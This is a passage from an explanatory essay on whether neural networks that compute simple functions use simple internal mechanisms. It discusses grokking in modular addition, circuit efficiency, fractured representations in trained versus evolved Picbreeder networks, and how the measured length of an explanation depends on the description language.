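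Degeneracy can favour the more wasteful mechanism. Suppose a function needs one tanh neuron and the network has two, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight. One solution sets the second neuron's outgoing weight to zero, which gives a λ of 3/2. Another gives both neurons the same incoming weight and splits the outgoing weight between them. Its λ is 5/4, because shifting the two incoming weights in opposite directions, in the right proportion, hardly changes the output. With enough data, the posterior favours the second solution, which has the lower λ even though it duplicates a neuron.

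A low coefficient does imply a short description of the weights, because a solution in a large region needs less precise weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, consider a sender who transmits a model first and then the data, encoded with the model's help. They prove that there is a code whose length exceeds the best possible by about λ log n, the same term as in the free energy. They also estimate, less formally, that each weight needs about (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits, where ε is the acceptable increase in loss. For a million weights and an ε of about one in a million, that is 10 bits per weight without degeneracy and 2 bits if λ is 100,000.

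They tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the coarseness at that point with an estimate of the learning coefficient. Over much of training, the two had a strong linear relationship (R² of 0.98), although the fit leaves out some of the saved copies. Nobody knows the true coefficients of models this large, and the estimates are sensitive to the estimation settings, so the agreement is mainly a check that the estimates measure something real.

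The estimated coefficient rose as the Pythia models trained, so training is not a steady movement towards more degenerate solutions. The models became more complex, presumably because the reduction in loss outweighed the added complexity, as the free-energy formula allows.

Some theorists have tried to connect the coefficient λ to programs more directly. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) starts from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that runs whatever program is written on its tape, and replaces each symbol of the program with a probability distribution over symbols. Programs then become points in a continuous space, where the same theory applies. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) associates each Turing machine with a point of this kind and studies how the geometry around it affects Bayesian learning. In this setting λ is a property of a program, and any symbol that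 never affects the output adds to the degeneracy. But an ordinary network has no program tape, so these results don't establish how λ relates to the algorithms in its weights.

### A network that changes its mechanism

The best-understood example of training replacing one mechanism with another is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only later learns to answer new ones correctly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. The network learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of these right while doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on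 the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

By then the network was using trigonometry:

1. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the two inputs using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the position of a + b, and going round the circle takes care of the remainder.
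3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.
4. It adds up these cosines over several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

It needs several frequencies because, at any single one, the best wrong answers score about 0.998 and almost tie with the right one. Different frequencies have different near-misses, so the total separates them. (Some transformers use another circular algorithm for the same task, and *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls the two "Clock" and "Pizza".)

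This explanation did well in tests. The main network used five frequencies. Removing any of them from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change.

To find out when the network acquired the algorithm, they removed the five frequencies from its outputs at each stage of training and measured the loss on the training pairs. This does little harm to a network that has memorised the answers and a lot of harm to one that calculates them. They found three phases:

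- *Memorisation* lasted for the first 1,400 passes. The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- *Circuit formation* lasted until about pass 9,400. Removing the frequencies did more and more harm, but the intact network's loss stayed flat on both training pairs and new ones.
- *Cleanup* lasted until about pass 14,000. The network lost its memorised answers, its weights shrank sharply, and it began to get new pairs right.

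The second phase shows that a mechanism can change a lot with little outward sign. But grokking is less direct evidence for step 2 than it looks, because the memorising network and the trigonometric one compute different functions, giving different answers to new pairs. A bias towards simple functions would therefore also favour the trigonometric one.

Networks that train on nearly all the pairs provide a better test. If a network has seen every pair, a lookup table and the trigonometric algorithm compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions can't favour either one. Nanda and colleagues trained one network on 90% of the pairs, which fixes the function on all but about 1,300 inputs. The network generalised immediately, and a sum of cosines at four frequencies explained 98.6% of the variation in its outputs. Training therefore produced a compact algorithm rather than a table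 with more than 11,000 entries. This supports step 2, but only where the difference in simplicity is very large.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use *weight decay* to explain why training would replace a mechanism that already gets every training example right. Weight decay is a common addition to the loss that penalises the sum of the squared weights. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and even at perfect accuracy the ordinary loss keeps falling as the right answer's logit rises further above the others. Larger weights give larger logits, so the ordinary loss pushes the weights to grow while weight decay pushes them to shrink.

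A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large logits with small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, the total loss can fall further if the more efficient one grows and the other shrinks. Grokking then requires a circuit that generalises and one that memorises, and the generalising circuit must be more efficient but slower to learn. A simplified simulation that met these conditions reproduced the delayed jump. Making the generalising circuit less efficient prevented the jump, and making both circuits learn equally fast removed the delay.

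The theory goes beyond the known facts because it makes efficiency depend on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. The trigonometric circuit already handles new examples and can stay as it is. There should therefore be a critical size of training set at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on modular addition:

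| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising gets less efficient with more data, and generalising does not | Train some networks on random labels, which they can only memorise, and others on large correct datasets | Confirmed, with a lot of variation between runs |
| A network that has grokked goes back to memorising if it continues on a small enough part of the data ("ungrokking") | Train on all pairs, then on subsets of different sizes | Accuracy on new pairs fell sharply, to near zero, below a certain size |
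| The strength of weight decay does not affect the accuracy after ungrokking | Repeat with different strengths | The curves almost coincide |
| Near the critical size, a network may end up with a mixture of both circuits ("semi-grokking") | 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs | At least 6 clear cases, one with 83% accuracy on new pairs |

The theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't strictly imply it, so six cases in 200 are modest support. Ungrokking is much stronger support, since nobody had reported it before and it also appeared on other tasks. Ungrokking shows, too, that training has no fixed preference for algorithms over tables. A table with a few entries is a small mechanism, and a network that has to produce only a few answers can do better by storing them.

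Weight decay distinguishes between mechanisms that compute the same function, as step 2 requires. In the earlier example with two weights, the sum of the squared weights was 2 in one network and about 10,000 in the other. This doesn't show that small weights also mean a simple algorithm. Between a lookup table and a trigonometric formula, though, the simpler algorithm also has the smaller weights when there is enough data.

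### How much depends on weight decay

When Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, grokking did not occur, and they saw no sign that the trigonometric circuit had begun to form. This makes it harder to attribute the simple mechanism to gradient descent, because its simplicity bias is supposed to work without any reward for simplicity in the loss.

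The kind of penalty also matters. Grokking also occurred with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, at two of the three rates the researchers tried. It never occurred with an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights and drives many of them to zero. A network with few nonzero weights is simple in an obvious sense, yet this pressure seems to have blocked the compact algorithm. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the trigonometric algorithm requires computation spread over many neurons, which weight decay and dropout encourage and L1 discourages. They ran only three seeds for each setting, and the L1 result may depend on the penalty strengths they chose. If it holds up, what counts as simple for a training procedure depends partly on which penalty it uses.

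Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and often much harder to produce. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself favours the same circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. That would strengthen step 2 considerably, but it is speculation, and a weak effect may not complete the shift to those circuits in a training run of normal length.

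Results with other moduli support the same conclusion. With a modulus of 53 instead of 113, the networks did not generalise at the original strength of weight decay, but did when it was five times as strong. Under Varma and colleagues' theory, the strength of weight decay should affect only how quickly networks generalise, so perhaps the networks with weaker weight decay would have generalised eventually. With a modulus of 401, where 30% of the pairs is about 48,000 examples, the networks learned the general solution immediately.

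*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) offers an explanation of grokking that doesn't involve simplicity. It finds trigonometric weights for a simpler network by direct calculation, and proposes that once the training loss has fallen to a certain value, a network can reduce it further only by learning the right features. On this account, training favours the trigonometric mechanism because it fits the training data better. That is hard to reconcile with ungrokking, in which a network that already has the right features loses them.

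### Small differences and larger networks

Even in modular addition, simplicity doesn't determine the details of the mechanism. There are 56 possible frequencies, and with a prime modulus they are all equally simple, since relabelling the numbers turns any one into any other. Nanda and colleagues' networks used different frequencies depending on their random starting weights. The main network used five frequencies, while others with the same architecture and training data used three or four.

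In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues tracked the frequencies through training and found that they compete. Frequencies that were strong in the initial weights, or that grew fastest in the first few steps, were more likely to survive, though neither property predicted survival perfectly. More frequencies survived when the network had more room to represent each number. If training always found the smallest sufficient mechanism, extra room should make no difference. Training can therefore favour simple mechanisms strongly enough to rule out a lookup table, but which of several similar algorithms the network learns can still depend on its starting weights and size.

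It is also unclear how well the theory of circuit efficiency applies outside such small tasks. Varma and colleagues assume two distinct groups of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, with nothing in between. A language model gets its low loss from many circuits that handle different things, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic. Efficiency is harder to define for these circuits because no single one fits the training data, and they also compete for limited space in the network. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter in language models too, but the experiments on modular addition can't show whether training would favour the simplest circuit for each job.

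## How training can leave a complicated mechanism behind a simple function

Gradient descent improves the weights a network already has, without comparing complete mechanisms. If a crude method gets most of the training examples right, training will usually reach that method first and then have to build on it. A network could therefore end up computing a simple function through several partial methods that accumulated during training. This possibility is the strongest reason to doubt step 2.

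### The low-hanging fruit prior

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* claims that training reaches combinations of small, separately useful circuits more often than compact algorithms that only work as a whole. It calls this tendency the *low-hanging fruit prior*, where "prior" means roughly which solutions training is likely to reach.

Suppose an algorithm has 20 yes-or-no parameters and does nothing useful until all 20 are right. A random search needs about 2²⁰ tries to find it, or roughly a million. Now suppose another algorithm consists of two circuits with 10 parameters each, and each circuit lowers the loss by itself. The search can find one circuit, keep it, and then look for the other, which takes about 2 × 2¹⁰ tries in total, or roughly two thousand.

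The reduction in search time can outweigh a difference in complexity. Finding three 10-parameter circuits takes about three thousand tries, so this search would find a 30-parameter patchwork long before a 20-parameter algorithm. A prior that halves the probability for every extra bit would instead make the 20-parameter algorithm about a thousand times more probable than the patchwork.

Real training is less extreme, because weights vary continuously and the slope of the loss often gives some guidance before a circuit is complete. Gradient descent can assemble a compact algorithm piece by piece if the parts help reduce the loss before the whole is in place.

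The saddle-to-saddle theory is also based on training that adds one unit at a time, which in that theory leads to simple functions. The two ideas are compatible because a network that stops training early has few circuits and computes something simple. If training continues, the network adds more circuits and tends to keep the early ones. The researchers found that large circuits mostly survived to the end in small models and in models that had not finished training, though a network that runs short of weights may overwrite some.

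### Digits, patterns and frequencies

Unlike a preference for the smallest mechanism, the low-hanging fruit prior predicts that if a task has two solutions of similar complexity, the network will learn both, at least in part.

The researchers tested this with images that combined a handwritten digit with one of a set of patterns. Both carried the same label from 0 to 9, so a network could classify every image from either one. The digits and the patterns were about equally complex, each with an effective dimension of around 100. The network learned both at similar rates, in separate modules. (In the MNIST-CIFAR experiment, networks ignored the vehicles, but vehicles are presumably much harder to learn than digits, and the prediction covers only solutions of comparable difficulty.)

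Training can add a second circuit to one that already works because the two together reduce the loss further. The researchers illustrate this with a simplified calculation. Suppose each circuit classifies 90% of the images correctly with full confidence and gives ten classes equal probability on the rest. The loss on each remaining image is ln 10, about 2.3, so either circuit alone has an average loss of 0.23. If the circuits fail independently, both fail on only 1% of images, and the average loss with both falls to 0.023. In the real network, removing one circuit also raised the loss by roughly a factor of ten.

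The calculation also limits what we can conclude about step 2 from the experiment. The second circuit adds machinery, but a network with both circuits gets more images right than a network with one, so it computes a different function.

The same objection applies to the other experiment, which used a version of Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network. The network learned several circuits, one for each trigonometric frequency. It needs more than one frequency to rule out near-misses, so the circuits are less redundant than they look. They did form in sequence, as the theory predicts, but two or three often appeared almost together, which would be unlikely if training produced them one by one at random moments. The researchers acknowledge that this complicates their account.

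Both experiments support the claim that training accumulates useful parts, but a counterexample to step 2 needs two networks that compute the same function, one with a simple mechanism and one with a complicated mechanism.

### Two ways to draw a skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared pairs of networks that come very close to this. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user picked favourites from 15 images, and the site produced mutated offspring from them. Each image came from a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's function for every pixel. Each internal neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can draw what it computes as a picture too.

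Kumar and colleagues chose three Picbreeder networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rewrote each one as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. Then they trained the same architecture from random weights for 100,000 steps to reproduce the image, using all 256 × 256 pixels at every step. The trained network's skull looks identical to the evolved network's.

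This is a good test of step 2 for two reasons. Training covered every pixel, leaving no unseen pixels where the two networks could give different answers. The architecture can also express a tidy solution, because the evolved network is one.

The two skull networks have little in common internally. The evolved network is symmetrical from its early layers onwards, has separate neurons for the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network has many more patterns, most of them irregular and full of fine detail. None of its 12 internal layers represents the left and right sides as mirror images, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

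Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network as having a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle the two sides of what could be a single regularity, and entangled because features that should vary independently share weights. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*.

To test the difference, the researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the image at each value. In the evolved skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swings the stem. In the trained networks, most of these sweeps smeared the image or broke its symmetry, and those that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. The researchers chose which sweeps to print to try to show each network at its best, but they also published all the others.

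The sweeps measure something slightly different from simplicity. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed network that draws a skull might have no separate control for winking, because drawing a single still image does not require one. The number of distinct patterns is more relevant to step 2, and the trained mechanism is more complicated by that measure too.

The skull's history suggests why. Its ancestors became symmetrical between iterations 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later networks inherited the symmetry. The trained network was trained directly on the finished image and learned each side separately. Aiming directly at a target may be the problem, whichever algorithm is used. When an earlier study gave the same evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals.

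### How far the skull generalises

Kumar and colleagues found the trained skull network disorganised even when they looked beyond individual neurons. When they re-expressed each layer in terms of its principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most, the network looked slightly more organised, but nowhere near as organised as the evolved one. They also varied the weights along random directions, which does not depend on any choice of neurons, and again got meaningful changes from the evolved skull and distortions from the trained one. Networks made only of ReLU neurons were fractured as well.

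The more serious objection is that drawing one picture is an unusual task. A network that draws a single skull can store both halves, so it benefits much less from learning a general rule about symmetry than a network that has to draw a million different skulls. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open, because more pictures might also produce more fractures and a lower loss.

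There is some evidence of irregular mechanisms in large models. In 2025, GPT-4o's image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed all three times with an ape's hand, which suggests that it had no general procedure for adding a thumb. But this inconsistency makes the model's function irregular too, so the example doesn't show whether models that behave uniformly also have irregular mechanisms.

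Changing the architecture helps somewhat. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, replaced its other weights with random ones and trained it again. Some of the retrained network's internal patterns were symmetrical. They also pruned dense trained networks by repeatedly finding pairs of neurons in the same layer that behaved almost identically, removing one of each pair and retraining. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining patterns were clearer and more symmetrical. Cutting networks to the same size by other methods did not have this effect. So training had left a lot of redundancy in the network.

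Network depth also mattered. Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights they could change slightly while a vision-language model still recognised the object in the image. For each image, the score peaked at a particular depth and dropped quickly in shallower or deeper networks. The score is crude because it also counts weights that have no effect on the image, but it agreed with what the researchers saw when they compared the networks' internal patterns.

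Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. They trained a second network to compress the main network's internal activity into a few numbers and reconstruct it, and penalised the main network for activity that the second one could not reconstruct. Irregular patterns are hard to compress, so the penalty favours regular ones. With this penalty, gradient descent produced butterfly networks with noticeably more symmetrical internals. The method did not work from every random start, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body a little less accurately.

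These replies show that gradient descent can reach tidier mechanisms, which weakens any claim that fracture is inevitable. But they give little support to step 2, because the four-step argument relies on a bias that needs no special encouragement, and here the researchers had to encourage tidiness through the wiring, the pruning or the loss.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that the mechanism behind a function matters as soon as training continues, even if the outputs are the same. One of their tasks was the V-shaped function y = |x|. They compared networks trained on it with networks they had built by hand, in which a single weight sets the slope of both arms. They then retrained each network on the right arm only, first towards a slightly different slope and then back to the original, many times over. The hand-built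 networks preserved the left arm much better. Networks from Picbreeder had the same advantage over trained copies of themselves. However, a large enough jump in slope could break a hand-built network's symmetry too.

Lehman and Stanley add that several orderly mechanisms can fit the same data. Between −1 and 1, the V shape is also one piece of a repeating triangular wave, and a network built around the wave would be just as orderly as one built around the V. Even if training produces a simple mechanism, it may not be the one a researcher has in mind.

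### What the function leaves open

In a linear network, we can work out exactly how far the function determines the internals. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses networks with two layers. The first multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ to give the hidden values, and the second multiplies those by W₂ to give the output, so the function depends only on the product W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged but can change the hidden values almost arbitrarily. The same function can therefore have infinitely many internal representations.

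Braun and colleagues distinguish four kinds of solution, all with the lowest possible training error. Two, the general and the least-squares solutions, allow almost any hidden representation. Of the other two, one has the smallest possible hidden activity and the other has the smallest possible weights. In both, individual neurons still look arbitrary, but the similarity between the hidden representations of two given inputs doesn't change from one such solution to another.

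In one example, a network receives a random code for each item in a family tree and has to output the item's place in the tree. In a least-squares solution, the similarities between items inside the network had a structure unrelated to the tree. In the solution with the smallest activity, items that were close in the tree were also close inside the network. The solution with the smallest weights showed the tree only faintly, because its hidden values also reflected the random codes.

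Robustness to noise in the weights narrows the range of possible internals, but robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not. In these networks, almost any internals are compatible with good performance on new data. This counts against step 2, because people often take such performance as a sign that a network has found the real structure of a task.

The two-weight network from earlier shows why noise in the weights is different. Random errors of about 0.01 in each weight change the product of a and b by about 0.014 when both are 1, but by about 1 when a = 100 and b = 0.01. Small, balanced weights are more robust to this noise, and weight decay also favours them.

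Small starting weights have a similar effect without any penalty. With small enough training steps, a² − b² stays constant in this network because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. Weights that both start near zero therefore finish nearly equal in size, while weights that start at very different sizes stay unbalanced. The random batches in SGD may add to the effect by perturbing the weights throughout training, but we can't tell how strongly from a result about finished solutions.

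The result for linear networks shows that a function does not determine its mechanism, but not that training tends to produce a bad one. Every solution in these networks multiplies by one matrix and then by another, so it is hard to call one mechanism more complicated than the rest.

### Fragmentation as the default

The philosopher David Freeborn, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, argues that it usually does. His thesis is that fragmentation is the normal outcome of deep learning and that a unified mechanism needs special conditions. By fragmentation he means internal components that each handle one region of the inputs and have nothing to do with each other, like a student who has memorised sums without learning to add. He gives three reasons:

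- *Availability.* Large networks can fit data in a great many ways, including by treating each part of the data separately. They can even memorise completely random labels.
- *Discoverability.* Small adjustments to the weights reach methods that work locally before they reach a rule that covers everything. Image networks, for example, often rely on texture or background instead of shape.
- *Stability.* Once a patchwork fits the training data, the loss gives little or no reason to reorganise it.

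Unification therefore requires something to counteract these tendencies. In modular addition, Freeborn identifies two conditions for it. There must be steady pressure towards simpler solutions, which weight decay provides, and a simple regularity that the architecture can represent. He tentatively adds a third, a suitable encoding of the inputs. He thinks language models use piecemeal heuristics for arithmetic because such conditions are missing. Architectures with built-in symmetries should do better because they rule out many patchworks from the start, but adding parameters alone should not help.

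Much of Freeborn's evidence concerns the functions that networks compute rather than the mechanisms that compute them. A network that memorises sums gives wrong answers to new ones, and a network that relies on texture misclassifies an object with an unusual surface. These networks compute more complicated or less useful functions than we wanted, which is a problem for step 1 or for the training data. Freeborn also pictures a ReLU network as a dome made of many flat panels. But the panels share weights, so a few neurons can produce many panels, and a surface with many pieces need not have a fragmented mechanism. He accepts that local pieces can capture real structure if the network organises them coherently.

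The stability argument is the one that could undermine step 2, and it is even stronger there than in Freeborn's own examples. Two mechanisms for the same function always have the same loss, so the loss alone cannot favor one over the other, however long training continues. Any preference must come from something else, such as the starting weights, the training path, noise, or a penalty.

But Freeborn overstates how stable a patchwork is when a network has only memorised its examples. He writes that without weight decay the modular arithmetic network goes on memorising indefinitely. Sheppard and colleagues trained transformers on a closely related task, division modulo 97, with no weight decay or other penalty, and all eight runs eventually generalised. They took a median of 1.255 million steps, about 13 times the 98,000 needed with weight decay. Perfect accuracy still leaves some loss to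 reduce, so the network keeps changing and eventually generalises.

The compression penalty could make networks generalise far sooner. The fastest version, which used no weight decay, took a median of 11,000 steps, although two of its eight runs had still not generalised after 4 million.

Grokking suggests that longer training may consolidate a patchwork, though how long this takes depends heavily on the pressure applied. Kumar and colleagues doubt that longer training would solve the problem in large models. Grokking is sensitive to the strength of weight decay and the amount of data, and they expect it to be harder to get right when one network is learning many abilities at once. It is also unclear whether more training would simplify the skull network. A memorising network can lower its training loss by switching to the general algorithm, but the skull network already draws its picture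 almost perfectly, so it has very little loss left to reduce.

### When step 2 is a reasonable bet

Modular addition and the skull are close to opposite extremes. Training on only 30% of the inputs was enough to produce a compact algorithm for modular addition, while training on every pixel of the skull produced a disorganized mechanism. The differences between the two cases suggest what to look for in other networks.

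| What to check | Step 2 looks safer if... | Step 2 looks unsafe if... |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | training included weight decay or a similar penalty and continued long after the network fitted its data | there was no penalty, or training stopped as soon as the outputs were good |
| Savings | one rule replaces thousands of separate cases | a rule saves little, like symmetry in a single picture |
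| Rivals | the alternatives are far larger than the compact mechanism | several partial methods of similar size each lower the loss |
| Path | parts of the compact mechanism are useful before the whole is complete | it only works once everything is in place |
| Architecture | the design builds in the relevant regularity | the network has ample room to store the same thing several times |

I inferred these conditions from a few experiments on small networks, so their presence is better grounds for suspecting a complicated mechanism than their absence is for ruling one out.

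 They rest mainly on toy tasks, and nobody has varied all five in a single study.

Large language models probably belong on both sides of the table. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data on each topic could explain the mixed evidence about them. Researchers have found regular, low-dimensional structures inside language models for concepts such as days of the week and colours, which appear constantly in text. But GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when a prompt was changed without altering its meaning. If Sheppard and colleagues are right, step 2 could hold for how a model handles common topics and fail for how the same model handles rare ones.

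## From a simple mechanism to a short human-readable explanation

Step 3 is the claim that if a network computes its function by a simple mechanism, somebody can describe that mechanism briefly in terms people understand. The length of the description depends on the language it is written in. "Nf3" fully describes a chess move to a reader who knows the notation, but a reader who has never seen a chessboard needs a page or more.

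### The invariance theorem

The usual answer to this worry is the *invariance theorem*, the formal version of the earlier point that a change of language adds at most a fixed number of bits. Let K_U(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x in a language U, and K_V(x) the same for a language V. If both languages are universal, meaning that each can express any computation, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

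|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This holds because an interpreter for V, written in U, can be put in front of the shortest V program for x to make a U program for x. So K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

At worst, a change of language adds c bits to the shorter of two explanations and removes c bits from the longer one, so their ranking is certain to stay the same only if they differ by more than 2c. Suppose c is 1,000 bits, the size of a 125-character program, which would be very compact for an interpreter. A million-bit lookup table is still longer than a one-line formula in either language. But two paragraph-long explanations of the same network might differ by only 50 bits, and then the theorem doesn't determine which is shorter in the other language.

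The theorem also doesn't keep c small, since anyone can design a language with a single symbol for their favourite explanation. In the comments on Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), one reader points out that changing the background language can make anything complex count as simple. Another suggests that the constant matters more when there is less data.

### Counting gates

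XOR is small enough to show the problem exactly. The subtracting mechanism computes it as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and the two-case mechanism computes it as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". The table shows how many gates each takes when written out directly in different languages.

| Primitives | Subtracting | Two-case |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 4 | 5 |
| AND, OR, NOT, "x and not y" | 3 | 3 |
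| "x and not y", OR, NOT | 4 | 3 |
| AND, NOT | 7 | 8 |
| NAND ("not both") | 6 | 5 |
| Threshold neurons | 3 | 3 |

With AND, OR and NOT gates, the subtracting mechanism is shorter. If we replace AND with "x and not y", the two-case mechanism becomes shorter, because it needs only two of the new gates and an OR. The subtracting mechanism now needs two gates instead of one for "A and B", because "A and B" becomes "A and not (not B)".

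Choosing a language with as few primitives as possible, to make the comparison fairer, doesn't settle it, because the pair AND and NOT is minimal, as is NAND by itself, and the two languages give different results. The comparison is a tie if the primitives are threshold neurons, which the two example networks were built from.

Gate counts vary even more with the choice of primitives than program lengths do with the choice of language. A program can define an abbreviation once and reuse it, which is why the invariance theorem limits the effect of changing languages to a constant. A plain list of gates has no abbreviations, so a missing primitive adds gates every time the mechanism uses it.

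### The language of training

One possible solution is to measure the length of explanations in whatever language the training process uses. If training favours mechanisms that are short in that language, then length in that language is the relevant kind of simplicity.

The parameter-function map suggests one way to measure the "length" of a mechanism. In Solomonoff induction, an object's prior probability is the chance that a universal computer produces it when fed random bits. A commenter on Furman's essay proposes replacing the computer with a network architecture and the random bits with random weights. A mechanism's length would then be −log₂ of the probability that random weights implement it. Furman thinks this could be 80% of the answer, with the rest coming from how SGD differs from Bayesian learning.

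This measure fits the argument well, but it can't express an explanation because it only assigns a number to a region of weight space, without describing what the weights there do.

Weight decay suggests another candidate, the sum of the squared weights. XOR again shows how this sum can differ from a count of logical operations. Suppose the two middle neurons are ReLUs.

- For the two-case mechanism, one neuron computes A − B and the other B − A, and the output adds them. The six weights are all 1 or −1, so their squares sum to 6.
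- For a close relative of the subtracting mechanism, one neuron computes A + B and the other A + B − 1, which is positive only if both inputs are 1. The output is the first minus twice the second. Five weights are 1 and one is −2, so their squares sum to 9.

Rescaling the weights to minimise each sum without changing the function gives about 5.7 and 8.5. Weight decay would therefore favour the two-case mechanism, which has the smaller sum but the longer formula in AND, OR and NOT. A researcher who preferred the shorter formula because training favours simplicity would be choosing the mechanism that weight decay disfavours.

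This calculation covers one tiny network, and a different type of neuron or penalty could change the result. Such choices seem to matter in real training too, since Nanda and colleagues' networks learned the trigonometric algorithm under weight decay but not under an L1 penalty. The kind of simplicity that training favors probably depends on the architecture and the training settings.

### Whether human concepts fit

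The trigonometric algorithm has a short description partly because mathematicians had already invented the cosine. Networks may also use quantities that nobody has named.

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, gives the example of a loop counter. The counter has a simple job inside a program but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who looks only at which inputs make it large or small may never work out what it is. They need to understand the program around it, so a short label for the counter depends on a longer explanation of the rest.

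The complexity of even familiar concepts isn't obvious. "Dog" could be one simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it isn't clear whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complicated than "dog". The meaning of an internal quantity can also depend on the task. The essay gives an example from its author's study of how small language models handle relative clauses, where some features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. On the examples from the whole dataset that activated them most strongly, many of the same features seemed to have a more specific role.

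The essay also discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can follow a rule without representing it anywhere. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of many circuits and heuristics, none of which represents the rule for knights. "It knows how knights move" would be a short and accurate description of what the program can do, but it would explain nothing about how the program does it, and the real explanation might be very long.

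These examples show that a mismatch is possible, but not how common it is. The essay accepts that many directions in a network's internal activity stand for recognisable things, and objects only to assuming that all or nearly all of them do. In step 3, the length of an explanation therefore depends on how much of the mechanism uses quantities people already have names for.

### Three measures of an explanation

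Once a researcher has chosen a language, there is still the question of what to count. The three measures that Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish each have a name, and for all of them a lower value means a simpler explanation:

- *Parsimony* is the number of entities that the explanation posits.
- *Conciseness* is its description length in bits, given a background theory that the reader already knows.
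- *Complexity* is its Kolmogorov complexity.

Parsimony, conciseness and Kolmogorov complexity can give very different results. Suppose one explanation describes a network as looking up its answer in a stored table, and includes the full table of the squares of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Another describes a circuit of 12 logic gates. By parsimony, the table is simpler because it counts as one entity and the circuit as twelve. By conciseness, the circuit is much simpler because it takes about 120 bits at ten bits per gate, while the table takes about 20,000 at 20 bits per entry. By Kolmogorov complexity, the two are close because a very short program can list the first thousand squares.

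Another problem with parsimony is that the writer decides what counts as an entity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it slippery for this reason, and note that it treats very complex objects and very simple ones alike. Conciseness depends on a similar choice of background theory, since an explanation can leave out whatever the reader already knows. An explanation that mentions a Fourier transform is shorter for an engineer than for most other people, who would need the transform explained.

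### Sparse explanations and short ones

The choice of simplicity measure matters in practice for *sparse autoencoders*, a popular tool for breaking down a network's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites one layer's activations as a sum of entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognisable thing. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, so its simplicity is usually measured by sparsity, a form of parsimony.

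Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length instead. They imagine sending the activations to a friend in two parts. One part is a list of the active features for each set of activations, and the other is the dictionary, which the friend needs to turn the lists back into activations. The lists grow with the amount of data but the dictionary doesn't, so with enough data the lists account for nearly all the cost. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each active feature's strength takes B bits, one list needs at most about

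L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits,

because the sender has to specify which features are active as well as how strongly. A bigger dictionary usually allows fewer active features but makes each one more expensive to identify.

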